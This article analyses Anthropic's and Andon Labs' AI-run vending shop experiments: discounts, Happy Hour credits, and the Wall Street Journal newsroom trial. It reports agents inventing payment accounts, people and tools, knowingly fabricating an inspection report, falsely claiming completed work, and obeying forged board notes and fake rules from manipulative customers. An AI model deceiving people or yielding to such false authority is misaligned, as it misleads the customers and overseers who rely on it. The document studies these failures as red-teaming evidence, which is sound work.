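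Anthropic gave Cash a tool to set objectives for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. Cash banned margins under 50% and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval.

Some of these targets conflicted. The easiest way to sell 100 items in a week is to make them cheap, and Cash's quarterly revenue target rewarded even unprofitable sales. The margin rule was the main protection against discounts. It allowed no discount on an item already priced at a 50% margin, but it allowed up to 20% off an item that cost $8 and sold for $20, which would lower the price to $16.

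The two agents would negotiate and, Graham told CBS News, eventually settle on a price to offer the employee. Not every employee got a bargain. Graham also showed the programme a message from one who asked why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet.

After Cash arrived, Anthropic counted about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many.

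That approval rate may be consistent with the large fall in discounts, because Cash saw only the requests that Claudius passed on. Claudius may have turned down many customers itself once it knew it would have to ask, in which case the requirement to ask was more useful than Cash's decisions.

Claudius was also good at persuading Cash to make exceptions. Backlund said the two would end up agreeing after enough messages. Petersson guessed that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath. When they talked for hours, their messages filled the context window and crowded out outside information, presumably including the state of the accounts.

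### From discounts to refunds and credits

A discount gives up only part of the revenue from a sale. Anthropic said that Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits "in the place of discounts", even though both meant giving up all the revenue.

An increase in refunds could cancel out the savings from fewer discounts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the shop used to give 100 discounts of 25% on $20 items and 10 full refunds on the same items. The discounts cost it $500 and the refunds $200, for a total of $700. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop gives 20 discounts costing $100 and 30 refunds costing $600, which still totals $700.

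Anthropic published only the percentage changes, so the total could have risen or fallen. The business also expanded during phase two, so the changes per sale may be different. If sales had doubled, a tripling of refunds would be only a 50% increase per sale, and discounts would have fallen by 90% per sale instead of 80%.

Some of the extra refunds were probably justified, because Claudius could now take payment in advance and would have to return the money if an order failed to arrive. A shop that never gave refunds would be worse, and some newer Claude models have avoided paying refunds in Andon Labs' simulations.

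Cash's priorities may also have encouraged refunds. In the message banning margins under 50%, Cash also told Claudius to watch the tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery". Service recovery means making amends to a customer after something has gone wrong, often with a refund or a credit. An agent that can't offer discounts but has orders to make amends will naturally turn to refunds and credits.

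If a shop has healthy margins, a store credit can cost it less than the credit's face value. A $20 credit spent on an item the shop bought for $10 uses up $10 worth of stock, and some customers never use their credit. But if the customer would otherwise have paid cash for the item, the shop loses $20 in revenue, which seems to be how Anthropic counted it.

Anthropic concluded that having a chief executive, Cash, "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance". It thought the business might have started to make money in spite of Cash. The video, however, credits the extra agents and other changes to the set-up with reducing some of the losses, though someone in it also says that having Claude as both chief executive and store manager was "just too similar". The written conclusion is more convincing because Anthropic had counted what Cash approved. Even so, discounts might have stayed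 higher without Cash.

### The all-night conversations

Cash was supposed to make Claudius more disciplined, but Anthropic staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" on four continents, although the real shops were on two. Claudius congratulated it and added that 27 notes recorded the journey.

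Anthropic compared these exchanges to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in Claude 4's system card, a document about the model's testing and safety. Andon Labs once grouped the agents' messages by meaning and found a cluster that a language model labelled with terms such as religious and existential. Backlund complained that the agents were using up paid computing to send each other emojis.

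The habit could also get in the way of serving customers. Andon Labs' safety report describes a chief-executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, at an unnamed site, that needed staff to pay some refunds by hand. After waiting more than 30 minutes for a reply, the agent was writing in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse and the annihilation of its empire. It also created many notes and tasks that Andon Labs called practically meaningless. It should have told the customers that their money was coming and tried again in the morning.

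Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night conversations with what it called more aggressive prompting.

### Happy Hour

In August 2025, Andon Labs reported the most extreme known case of generosity by one of these agents, which involved store credit. The report changed the customers' names. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Claudius used in phase two, but Andon Labs doesn't say which of its machines this was, so it may not have been the one in Anthropic's office.

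The agent launched a Happy Hour to increase sales and priced everything at $1, including expensive special orders. A customer called Adam asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, was on the menu. The agent said yes and added it to an order that already included three tungsten cubes at $1 each, for a total of $14.

Another customer, Mark, couldn't see anything he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Andon Labs called this a loan with abysmal interest. The shop would get $1 immediately and pay back $50 in goods once some gummy bears arrived, which is 4,900% interest.

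Then a third customer, Ben, offered to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. At first the agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a good deal for the shop. Ben asked it to do the maths properly. The agent apologised, worked out that 1,000 credits of $50 came to $50,000, and called the purchase an incredible investment. It didn't ask how the shop would supply $50,000 worth of goods.

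Ben also got the agent to let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying:

| Step | Cash from Ben | Credit the shop owes Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben orders 1,000 credits of $50 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Ben pays the $1,000 price with credit | $0 | $49,000 |
| Ben pays for $13 of Happy Hour orders with credit | $0 | $48,987 |

This meant the shop had promised $49,000 in goods for which it had received nothing, which Andon Labs described as effectively a direct loss of that amount. No money had left the shop's account at that point. If Ben had spent all the remaining credit on goods with a 50% margin, supplying them would have cost the shop about $24,500. If he had spent it during Happy Hour, he could have had almost 49,000 items, whatever they cost the shop. The shop could not have honoured the promise in either case, because all seven of Andon Labs' machines together had made only a little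 over $14,000 in sales.

When someone eventually asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, it sent Andon Labs an urgent alert. It estimated that the goods it had sold would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It reported a balance of about $1,001 and said it risked bankruptcy without Ben's $1,000, which it called a major cash injection. Since it had let Ben pay with credit, the agent was probably counting money it had never received. It asked whether to revise some of the orders, and later cancelled orders made during the Happy Hour.

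The cash loss was therefore probably small, though Andon Labs gives no figure. Human review would almost certainly have stopped any Cybertruck purchase. An agent that could place orders and issue binding credit without review might have done much more damage.

A customer had asked the agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent was far more focused on improving those scores than on profit. Ben got 10 out of 10 for both. The shop's bank balance would have been a better score to include.

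### Better prompts and tired customers

Anthropic attributes the later fall in unwise discounts to better prompts and to its staff beginning to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

The published figures don't show how much of the drop in discounts came from Claudius becoming stricter and how much from customers asking less often. Discounts would fall by 80% if Claudius became much stricter and customers asked as often as before, but also if customers asked half as often and Claudius's approval rate fell to 40% of its earlier level. Anthropic would have to count how many customers asked for a discount in each period and how many got one. The requests to Cash can't replace those counts because they leave out customers Claudius refused without consulting Cash.

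The newsroom trial suggests that the agent's strictness depended partly on its customers. When The Wall Street Journal first switched on the older version, only a handful of colleagues could talk to it, and it enforced the rules strictly. After the rest of the journalists joined the channel and started negotiating, its resistance weakened, and within days it had given away almost everything, even though the model was the same throughout. An agent that seems strict with a few polite customers, or with an office that has lost interest, may just be under little pressure.

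The newer version, supervised by Seymour Cash, then faced customers who were still eager and had a week's practice. Cash ended the free promotion left over from the first week, and for a while Claudius refused both price cuts and special requests. This suggests the changes made discounts harder to get, though the newer model may have contributed as much as the prompts. Everything became free again only after someone produced a forged record of a board vote.

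## Payment details and other facts the agent made up

In phase one, Claudius took payments through Venmo, but Anthropic reported that for a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Claudius later got a tool for creating payment links, which gave it a reliable way to collect money. Claudius and Andon Labs' other agents also made up people, meetings, tools and documents.

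### The Venmo account

Anthropic describes the Venmo error in one sentence. The company has not published the invented name, how long Claudius gave it out, how many customers tried to use it, how much money was misdirected, or whether the name belonged to a real Venmo user. If it did, customers' money would have gone to a stranger; otherwise, they would have found nobody to pay and could have come back to ask.

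Lewis-Kraus instead writes that Claudius itself tended to make payments to the invented account, which added to its cash-flow problems. Anthropic's version is more likely, because its list of Claudius's tools in phase one includes no means of sending money. The sum was probably small in either case, since the metal cubes seem to have caused most of the shop's loss that month.

### Why a model can invent an account name

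A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text it already has. Venmo usernames follow familiar patterns, such as a business's name with a number after it, so a model can easily write one that looks right. But it can't tell from those patterns which username a particular shop uses. Claudius needed to find the real one in its instructions, notes or an earlier message, or ask Andon Labs.

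Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used the example of birthdays, which are arbitrary facts, like payment details. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also showed mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. A new office shop's Venmo account would probably not appear in the training text at all.

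Developers can train a model further to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of AI models discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, so guessing still scores better than saying "I don't know". They propose deducting *t*/(1 – *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is how confident the model should be before it answers. If *t* is 90%, the deduction is 9 points and the same guess earns about –8.9 points on average. A shop would want a high threshold for payment details, because giving a customer the wrong account is worse than giving none.

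Claude has some ability to avoid making up answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found internal activity that makes the model decline to answer by default. Other activity suppresses this default when the model recognises a name. If the model knows nothing else about the name, it can then make up an answer. By triggering this suppression artificially, the researchers got the model to claim that Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know, played chess. Claudius may have made a similar error, since "Venmo" was familiar and the shop's account was not, but nobody has published a study of what happened inside the model.

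Customers would have had little warning that an account name was invented. In the tests in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in only about 25% of their wrong answers, compared with 11% of their right ones.

### Payment links

For phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for creating payment links. Such a link normally opens a page showing the amount due, and the payment software supplies the seller's account. Claudius therefore no longer had to remember or type an account name.

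The tool also let Claudius collect payment before it placed an order. If a customer changed their mind about the hypothetical $60 tungsten cube after it arrived, the shop would be left with a cube that cost it $48 and that perhaps nobody else wanted. Payment in advance shifts that risk to the customer, who has to trust the shop to deliver or refund them.

Anthropic's December report doesn't mention the Venmo error again. Payment links should have prevented it whenever Claudius used them, because Claudius no longer had to supply the account details itself. But the links gave it no reason to be more careful about other facts, so it could still make up details such as a delivery date.

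A model may also make up information when a tool fails to supply it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for facts such as an account balance or a stock level, made it call the right tool, and had the tool return nothing usable. Under instructions like those a business might use, 14% of its answers were dishonest. Nearly all of these gave a value that the tool's result could not support.

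The rate of dishonest answers depended mostly on whether the tool reported its failure. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45% were when it reported success but had blanked out the value. Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, and the overall rate fell from 14% to under 1%. Like the price and delivery checks that Anthropic found effective in phase two, this remedy makes the model carry out a specific step rather than relying on it to be honest in general.

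### Sarah and the blue blazer

Claudius made up its strangest stories on 31 March and 1 April 2025, during phase one. On the first afternoon it described talking about restocking to Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. Lewis-Kraus adds that Claudius had complained to Andon Labs about an employee's "unprofessional language and tone" and said it had phoned the company's main office. Backlund replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that Andon Labs didn't have a main office.

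Claudius then claimed to have attended the signing of its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, it tried to send many emails to the company's security staff.

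When Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day, it used the date to explain why it had claimed to be human. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It notes that Claudius had discovered some deceptive parts of the set-up, such as the use of Slack instead of email, but doesn't claim that this caused the episode. It also links the episode to the unpredictability of models working through very long histories.

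The order of events suggests how one invention can lead to the next. Claudius answered doubts about Sarah by describing a made-up visit, and it explained its belief that it was human by describing a made-up meeting. The meeting was particularly risky because Claudius had it in its notes. An agent that relies on its notes can't easily tell a real meeting from an imaginary one, and better memory would have preserved the mistake.

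### Cash beside the machine

Claudius made up something similar in the newsroom trial, more than seven months later. Joanna Stern wrote in The Wall Street Journal that she found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash because Claudius had said it had left some there for her, though it had no way of putting cash anywhere.

Stern tells this story in her account of the first week, when Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7, and before she introduces the newer version, so it almost certainly involves the phase-one model. It is good evidence that the inventions didn't depend on anything peculiar to Anthropic's office, but little evidence of whether Sonnet 4.5 still made them.

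Andon Labs' August 2025 report, which covers agents running on six models, provides better evidence about later models. Andon Labs writes that the agents sometimes gave customers false information, for instance about the status of special orders, but doesn't give a rate, name the models responsible or include an example of a false order status. If an agent tells a customer that an order is on its way when nobody has placed it, the customer may wait weeks before asking again, and the shop loses the chance to correct its mistake early.

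### GPT-5's Amazon tool

One of the most elaborate fabrications in the report came from an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. When Backlund asked how it was using Amazon, the agent falsely claimed to have a script that logged in to Andon Labs' account, put the product in the cart, and stopped at the last page so that a person could approve the purchase.

When Backlund said he didn't think the tool existed, the agent answered that it had intended no deception and that nobody could see the script because it ran on a separate server. He then asked for the script's name and inputs, and the agent called it "amz_cart_stager" and listed five inputs, including the product number, quantity and delivery speed. Finally, Backlund warned that lying could lead to the agent's replacement or shutdown and asked whether it was completely sure. The agent offered to stop preparing carts "to avoid confusion" but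 never admitted that it couldn't prepare them. It then asked someone to buy a $299 Apple Watch.

Some of Backlund's questions encouraged the agent to make up more details, since asking for a tool's name assumes that the tool exists. But the agent had made up the script before he asked those questions, and he gave it several chances to withdraw the claim. The case also shows that this fault was not limited to Claude or to weak models, since GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest flagship at the time.

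### Forgetting, failing to check and deceiving

Andon Labs considers most of its agents' false statements unintentional. It says the correct information may no longer fit in the context window, or the agent may fail to use a tool that would have verified its claim. An agent that has lost the message cancelling an order needs better memory, while one that answers without opening the available order record needs a procedure that requires it to check. Either problem could have caused the Venmo error, and Anthropic has published no transcript that would show which one did.

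Andon Labs separates these errors from several cases that it says look more like intentional deception. In nearly all of them, the agent made something up to please a customer.

An apology is weak evidence that a false statement was an honest mistake, although the company notes that agents usually apologise and correct such mistakes when someone points them out. A model that tends to agree with its critics will apologise whether or not it knew that its statement was false. The agent in the Happy Hour case also told Ben he was right and corrected itself, and its correction made the deal far worse for the shop. GPT-5's refusal to back down isn't conclusive either, because a model may keep producing text that fits its earlier answers. Forgetting is a poor explanation for claims about a tool that never existed, but the report includes none of GPT-5's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model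 knew that its claims were false.

The evidence is stronger for gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model, because Andon Labs published some of the reasoning it wrote before replying. When asked who made sure prices were fair, this agent described a pricing and finance team with four roles. Petersson asked for the members' names. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that it had no names and should not fabricate real ones. It then made up four, beginning with Alex Martinez as pricing lead, and gave them to Petersson as fact.

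Petersson also asked the same model for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged that it had no file and could not send email, then added, "But we can say we did." It told Petersson that it had emailed him the document, gave him a made-up link, and claimed in a summary that an inspection on 31 July had found no fire hazards. Someone who relied on that summary might have skipped a real inspection.

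A model's written reasoning doesn't always show accurately how it reached its answer. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation when its internal activity showed no sign of one. But in the inspection case, the reasoning contains the true facts and the reply contradicts them, so the agent had neither forgotten the facts nor failed to check them. It is fair to call that deception, even though the agent seems to have been trying only to satisfy the request. All three published cases involve OpenAI models, so they don't establish that Claudius knowingly lied about Sarah or the Venmo account.

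### False claims by newer models

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs counted Claudius's false statements across the two phases, so there is no figure for them comparable to the 80% fall in discounts. Newer models still make false statements. In 2026, some agents in real shops marked orders as bought when nobody had bought them, and newer Claude models have lied to suppliers in simulations.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured a related fault in agents that review documents and code. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files each agent had opened. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of runs, Claude Fable 5 in 39% and Claude Opus 5 in 36%. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also made false claims, as did several Chinese models. The files were small enough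 to fit in each model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain why the agents left some unopened. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Although the tasks differ, a false claim to have read a file is much like a false claim to have placed an order, and outside checks seem to help with both. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that in one set of customer-service tests, agents wrongly announced success at a rate of 3% where an independent process could verify their actions, and 44–52% where none could. The shop can check a payment link by seeing whether the money reaches its account. An order status that an agent types into Slack goes unchecked unless the software compares it with the order record before the customer sees it.

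## Customers who claimed false authority

Some customers made false claims about who they were or what someone had already decided. A customer who haggles asks Claudius to lower a price it controls, and Claudius can decide by comparing the price with the cost. But a claim of authority, if true, would take the decision away from Claudius. An agent that knows every cost can still be fooled by a false claim, because it has to check the claim against something the customer can't write, such as a staff list, a record of votes or a message from Andon Labs.

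### The vote to name the chief executive

Before the new chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, started work, Claudius held a vote among Anthropic's staff on the agent's name. A staff member named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". According to Anthropic, a colleague then claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague next proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius then seems to have confused naming the agent with choosing someone for the job, and it announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive.

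Claudius should have counted only the votes that people cast themselves and compared the result with the question it had asked. Anthropic doesn't mention any financial loss. The people overseeing the project took control back from Mihir and gave it to Cash, as they had planned.

Petersson told a similar story on The Cognitive Revolution about a vote Claudius organised. As he remembered it, a customer claimed to be a friend of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and said Cook had told them that all 164,000 Apple employees supported one of the options. Claudius called this remarkable and added 164,000 votes. By August 2025, just over 500 people had used any of the seven machines that Andon Labs was running.

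Petersson didn't say what the vote was about, so it is unclear whether it was the one on the chief executive's name. In both stories one person reported other people's votes, but Anthropic's version doesn't mention Apple. In phase two Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for creating and reading Google forms, so that it could collect feedback. A form limited to one response per staff member would have prevented both mistakes.

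One of Andon Labs' agents created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman, without the customer falsely claiming any authority. Andon Labs doesn't say what the chairman did with the position.

### The copied Slack profile

At one of Andon Labs' sites, some people impersonated an employee of the company by creating an identical Slack profile. The software connecting the agents to Slack showed them only users' names, so an agent could hardly tell two people with the same name apart. The impostors persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order because a human still had to complete every purchase.

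Andon Labs counts this as a failure of the scaffolding and admits that better foresight could easily have prevented it. The software could have given the agent each account's unique identifier along with the name. In the votes, by contrast, Claudius failed to be suspicious even though it had enough information to be.

The agent is still partly to blame for the laptops. A real Andon Labs employee would have no obvious reason to want them sold for $5, so the price alone should have made the agent ask questions. If each laptop had cost the shop $1,000, a single sale would have lost $995, more than four times what Claudius lost in all of phase one.

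Andon Labs plans to keep a human in charge of high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such attempts. However, requiring human approval for purchases doesn't stop an agent from giving away what is already in the fridge.

### The newsroom trial: the older version

With its own staff losing interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic lent it to The Wall Street Journal, where it would face hostile customers in a setting that the company didn't control. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Joanna Stern's account of the trial, describes two versions of the shopkeeper:

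| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Supervisor | None | Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | A human approved each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 by itself |
| Time in charge | About a week | About two weeks |

The shop started with $1,000. The older version refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" when only a few journalists could chat with it. It also turned down cigarettes, saying they require a licence and have age restrictions, and expressed concern about selling underwear in an office.

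Nearly 70 journalists then got access. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a two-hour event when everything would be free, and presented it as research into how markets behave without prices.

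Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, claimed power over Claudius, which Long had not done when she changed what it took itself to be. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero. Giving goods away, which had been planned as a two-hour event, became the shop's normal practice.

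Claudius could have asked to see the rule, or asked Andon Labs whether it existed. Even a real rule about identities would not have justified no longer charging for crisps. Claudius should have removed the name from the chat and left the prices unchanged.

Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy the PlayStation it had ruled out, supposedly for marketing, along with a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. All of these arrived, and Claudius gave them away. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation and kept the fish.

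Stern had to approve purchases during this period, so the human check that stopped the $5 laptops was in place, but it didn't stop the PlayStation. She was testing the agent and had good reason to let it make bad decisions. A reviewer trying to protect the shop's money would presumably have refused, and the losses would have been smaller.

By this point Claudius was, in Stern's words, "more than $1,000 in the red". She may mean that it had lost slightly more than its starting balance, or that it had spent the balance and owed another $1,000, for a total loss of over $2,000. The headline on her article gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars". That fits the smaller figure better, especially if the shop got a refund on the PlayStation.

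### The newsroom trial: the newer version

The newer version started charging again and held firm until Long came back with forged documents. One presented the shop as a public-benefit corporation (a company that pursues a social purpose as well as profit) whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. The other was a set of notes from a board meeting that never took place. The notes named people in the Slack channel as board members and recorded that they had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions.

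Claudius told Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and that someone was trying to usurp its authority. Cash replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should publicly call the notes a fabrication if she couldn't. Cash wrote that its authority stood until then. But after the two agents discussed the matter further, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything became free again.

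Stern doesn't say whether any of the four confirmed the meeting. Their confirmation would have been a poor check, because Cash called them board members and so had apparently already accepted that the shop had a board and that these colleagues sat on it. Its only reason to think so may have been the forged papers. One of the four, Rob, was probably the Rob Barry who had talked the older version out of charging.

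Cash should have asked Anthropic or Andon Labs, which had put it in charge. Its authority came from how those companies had set up the shop, so a document posted in Slack could remove that authority only if the agents acted on the document.

The supervisor also gave Long a second way to succeed. She didn't have to persuade Cash directly, because Claudius passed on her claims and kept discussing them. Claudius could often talk Cash into exceptions, and this time the issue was whether Cash would keep its job.

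Stern gives no separate figure for what the newer version lost. With the $80 limit, it couldn't have bought a PlayStation on its own. But the limit applied to each order, not the total, so it could still have spent $960, nearly the whole starting balance, on twelve orders.

### Which version lost the money

Several accounts of the trial blame the newer version for losses that happened before it arrived. In *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, written for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins describes the trial as a test of the latest version of Claude. He mentions the debt of about $1,000 only after the forged board papers, as if it were the final result. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes the newsroom machine as an attempt to apply the lessons from Anthropic's office, says it "went even worse", and gives the PlayStation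 as an example.

In Stern's account, Sonnet 3.7, the phase-one model, bought the PlayStation, the fish and the wine, and the shop was already more than $1,000 down when Sonnet 4.5 and Cash took over. Readers can easily attribute these purchases to Sonnet 4.5, because Stern's article opens with Anthropic's offer of a newer version, then lists the worst purchases, and only later explains that there were two versions.

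The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* makes a different error when it reports that both agents accepted the board resolution "without question". Their messages show that they questioned it and identified it as a probable fraud. They still gave in, so teaching them to recognise forgeries would not have been enough.

Like the earlier version, the newer one did badly and ended up giving everything away. But it inherited a shop already in debt, so the final balance is a poor measure of how well it traded. *Incident 1313* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, treats the whole trial as one incident and notes that the exact start of the harm is unclear from the reporting.

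### Why Claudius gave in

Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up with instructions, conversations and past events, which could make it lose track more easily of its goals and the limits on what it should do. This explanation fits the behaviour of the older version, which became less strict as more people chatted with it.

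A full context window is a less convincing explanation for the board papers. Cash hadn't forgotten that it was in charge, because it had just said so in writing. Failures in the vending simulation also showed no clear link to a full context window.

A long conversation can also do harm well before the context window is full, because a model continues the text in front of it. Each reply in which Claudius plays along with a story makes it more likely to play along in the next. Long's 140 messages fit Backlund's observation that slow persuasion worked on Claudius much better than a quick attempt. But Backlund noted exceptions on The Cognitive Revolution. The 164,000 votes and the free bag of crisps each took only about two messages.

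The number of customers may matter as much as the length of their conversations. In the newsroom, one success was enough to change the price for everybody. Suppose each journalist has a 2% chance of getting Claudius to make everything free. With five journalists, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 – 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 70, it is 1 – 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%, even though Claudius is no more gullible. The 2% is invented, but the example shows how the same agent could seem strict in a small group and easy to fool in a large one.

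Logan Graham of Anthropic also told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers to users, but he didn't specify which were missing. Anthropic hadn't added any new classifiers (programs that screen messages) either. A classifier for detecting dangerous requests might not have helped much, since board meeting notes aren't obviously dangerous.

A simple prohibition is easier to defend. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, told never to reveal its secrets by email, kept them through 6,000 attempts. A shopkeeper can't refuse every customer request, but it could have a few equally firm rules, such as never changing who is in charge because of a customer's message.

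Anthropic again suspects that Claude's training to be helpful was the cause, and compares the agents to a friend who just wants to be nice. That could explain why Claudius wanted to please Barry, but hardly why it believed that Apple's entire workforce had voted in an office poll. Andon Labs writes that its agents often poorly understand their place in the world and what is reasonable, which seems to explain that belief better.

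### A disaster or a useful test

Stern called the trial "a complete disaster", which is a fair description of how Claudius ran the shop. Both versions were told to make a profit but ended up charging nothing. Claudius also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, and the cigarettes and underwear it had earlier turned down or had doubts about.

Graham saw the trial as successful red teaming. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen and regarded everything that broke as something to fix. He said that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this result was enormous progress. He expected that Claudius or a model like it would probably be able to make its owners a lot of money one day.

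The two views are compatible, because a red-teaming exercise is supposed to make the system fail. For perhaps $1,000 in losses, the trial showed that the agents could correctly identify a forged document and then obey it anyway, a weakness Anthropic hadn't reported from its own offices. Much of the rest was already known from there.

The trial offers only limited support for Graham's claim of progress. The newer version resisted for a while and recognised the forgery, whereas the older version obeyed a fake rule and, as far as Stern reports, didn't question it. But Barry's rule and Long's documents were different tricks, and nobody tried either one on both versions. Stern's article gives no results for models earlier than Sonnet 3.7.

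### How ordinary these customers were

Unlike Anthropic's staff, the journalists didn't work for the company that made the model, but they were very unusual customers in most other ways. Questioning people is part of their job, Anthropic had invited them to test the machine, and nobody was going to discipline them for forging the notes of a board meeting. They were trying to outwit Claudius because it was fun. Anyone who just wanted a free snack could have taken one, since the cabinet had no locks.

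Few people would spend hours and 140 messages to save a couple of dollars on a bag of crisps, so an ordinary office shop would probably face much less of this kind of persuasion. Andon Labs acknowledges that placing its machines in AI and technology companies may reduce realism, but accepts this for now because the customers provide so much free safety testing. If models improve and become aware that their situation is unusual, the company may move more of its machines to places with less hostile customers.

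Ordinary businesses do face people who claim false authority, though. Criminals impersonate executives and suppliers to trick employees into making payments. Such criminals are rare among a shop's customers, but they choose their targets, and an agent known to believe false claims would attract them. The copied Slack profile is closer to this kind of fraud than the Soviet vending machine is. The people who copied the profile exploited a flaw in the software, and they could have resold the laptops for hundreds of dollars each if no human had been checking purchases.

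## Whether the shop became profitable, and which changes helped

The shops in Anthropic's offices seem to have been making money while Claudius was giving everything away in the newsroom. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, but it didn't say which costs it had deducted, so it is unclear how much the shops earned. Anthropic gave much of the credit to required procedures and better research tools, and very little to the chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash.

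### What counts as a profit

A shop can make a profit on one measure and a loss on another. Revenue is what customers pay, minus refunds. Gross profit is what remains after the shop has paid for the goods it sold and their delivery. The shop then has to cover labour, stolen or spoiled stock, and the cost of running the AI model. This example uses invented numbers for one week:

| | Amount | Left over |
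|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $600 | $600 |
| Goods and delivery | –$330 | $270 (gross profit) |
| Labour, 3 hours at $30 | –$90 | $180 |
| Stolen or spoiled stock | –$40 | $140 |
| Model costs | –$80 | $60 |

The gross margin is 45%, but the shop keeps only 10% of its revenue as profit. Even that excludes the cost of the people who built the software, approved purchases and sorted out mistakes. If the shop had to pay someone $50 an hour for two hours of this work, its $60 profit would become a $40 loss.

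Anthropic's chart for phase one shows the shop's net value, which should reflect everything Claudius paid for, including Andon Labs' hourly fee. The December charts show weekly profit for all locations combined, as well as units sold and margin for each of the 15 best-selling products. Anthropic doesn't define profit for these charts, so the weekly figure may or may not account for labour and theft, which product margins usually leave out.

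Anthropic hasn't published the shops' labour bill, stock losses or model costs. It also hasn't published a separate profit figure for each location, so a bad week in London could go unnoticed if San Francisco did well.

The shops may also have had some free labour. Andon Labs stocked the shelves, but Anthropic also thanks two people for stocking them "in their respective offices", presumably New York and London, and doesn't say whether the shops paid for their time.

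Andon Labs' simulation also leaves out model costs. Backlund said on The Cognitive Revolution that he was sure a person would cost more than any of the models, but that the company hadn't looked into it. This is less obvious for a small office shop, since a person could probably run one in a few hours a week, while Claudius and Cash sometimes messaged each other all night.

Advance payments could also make some weeks look more profitable than they were. If Anthropic counted income when it arrived and costs when the shop paid them, a week with many advance payments would show a profit, and the cost of the goods would appear in a later week. These timing differences mostly even out over several months, so they are unlikely to explain a long run of profitable weeks.

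### The results from April to December 2025

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's weekly chart shows heavy losses in April and May. Some of these losses came after 17 April, when the earlier chart of the shop's net value ends. Anthropic hasn't explained what went wrong in May.

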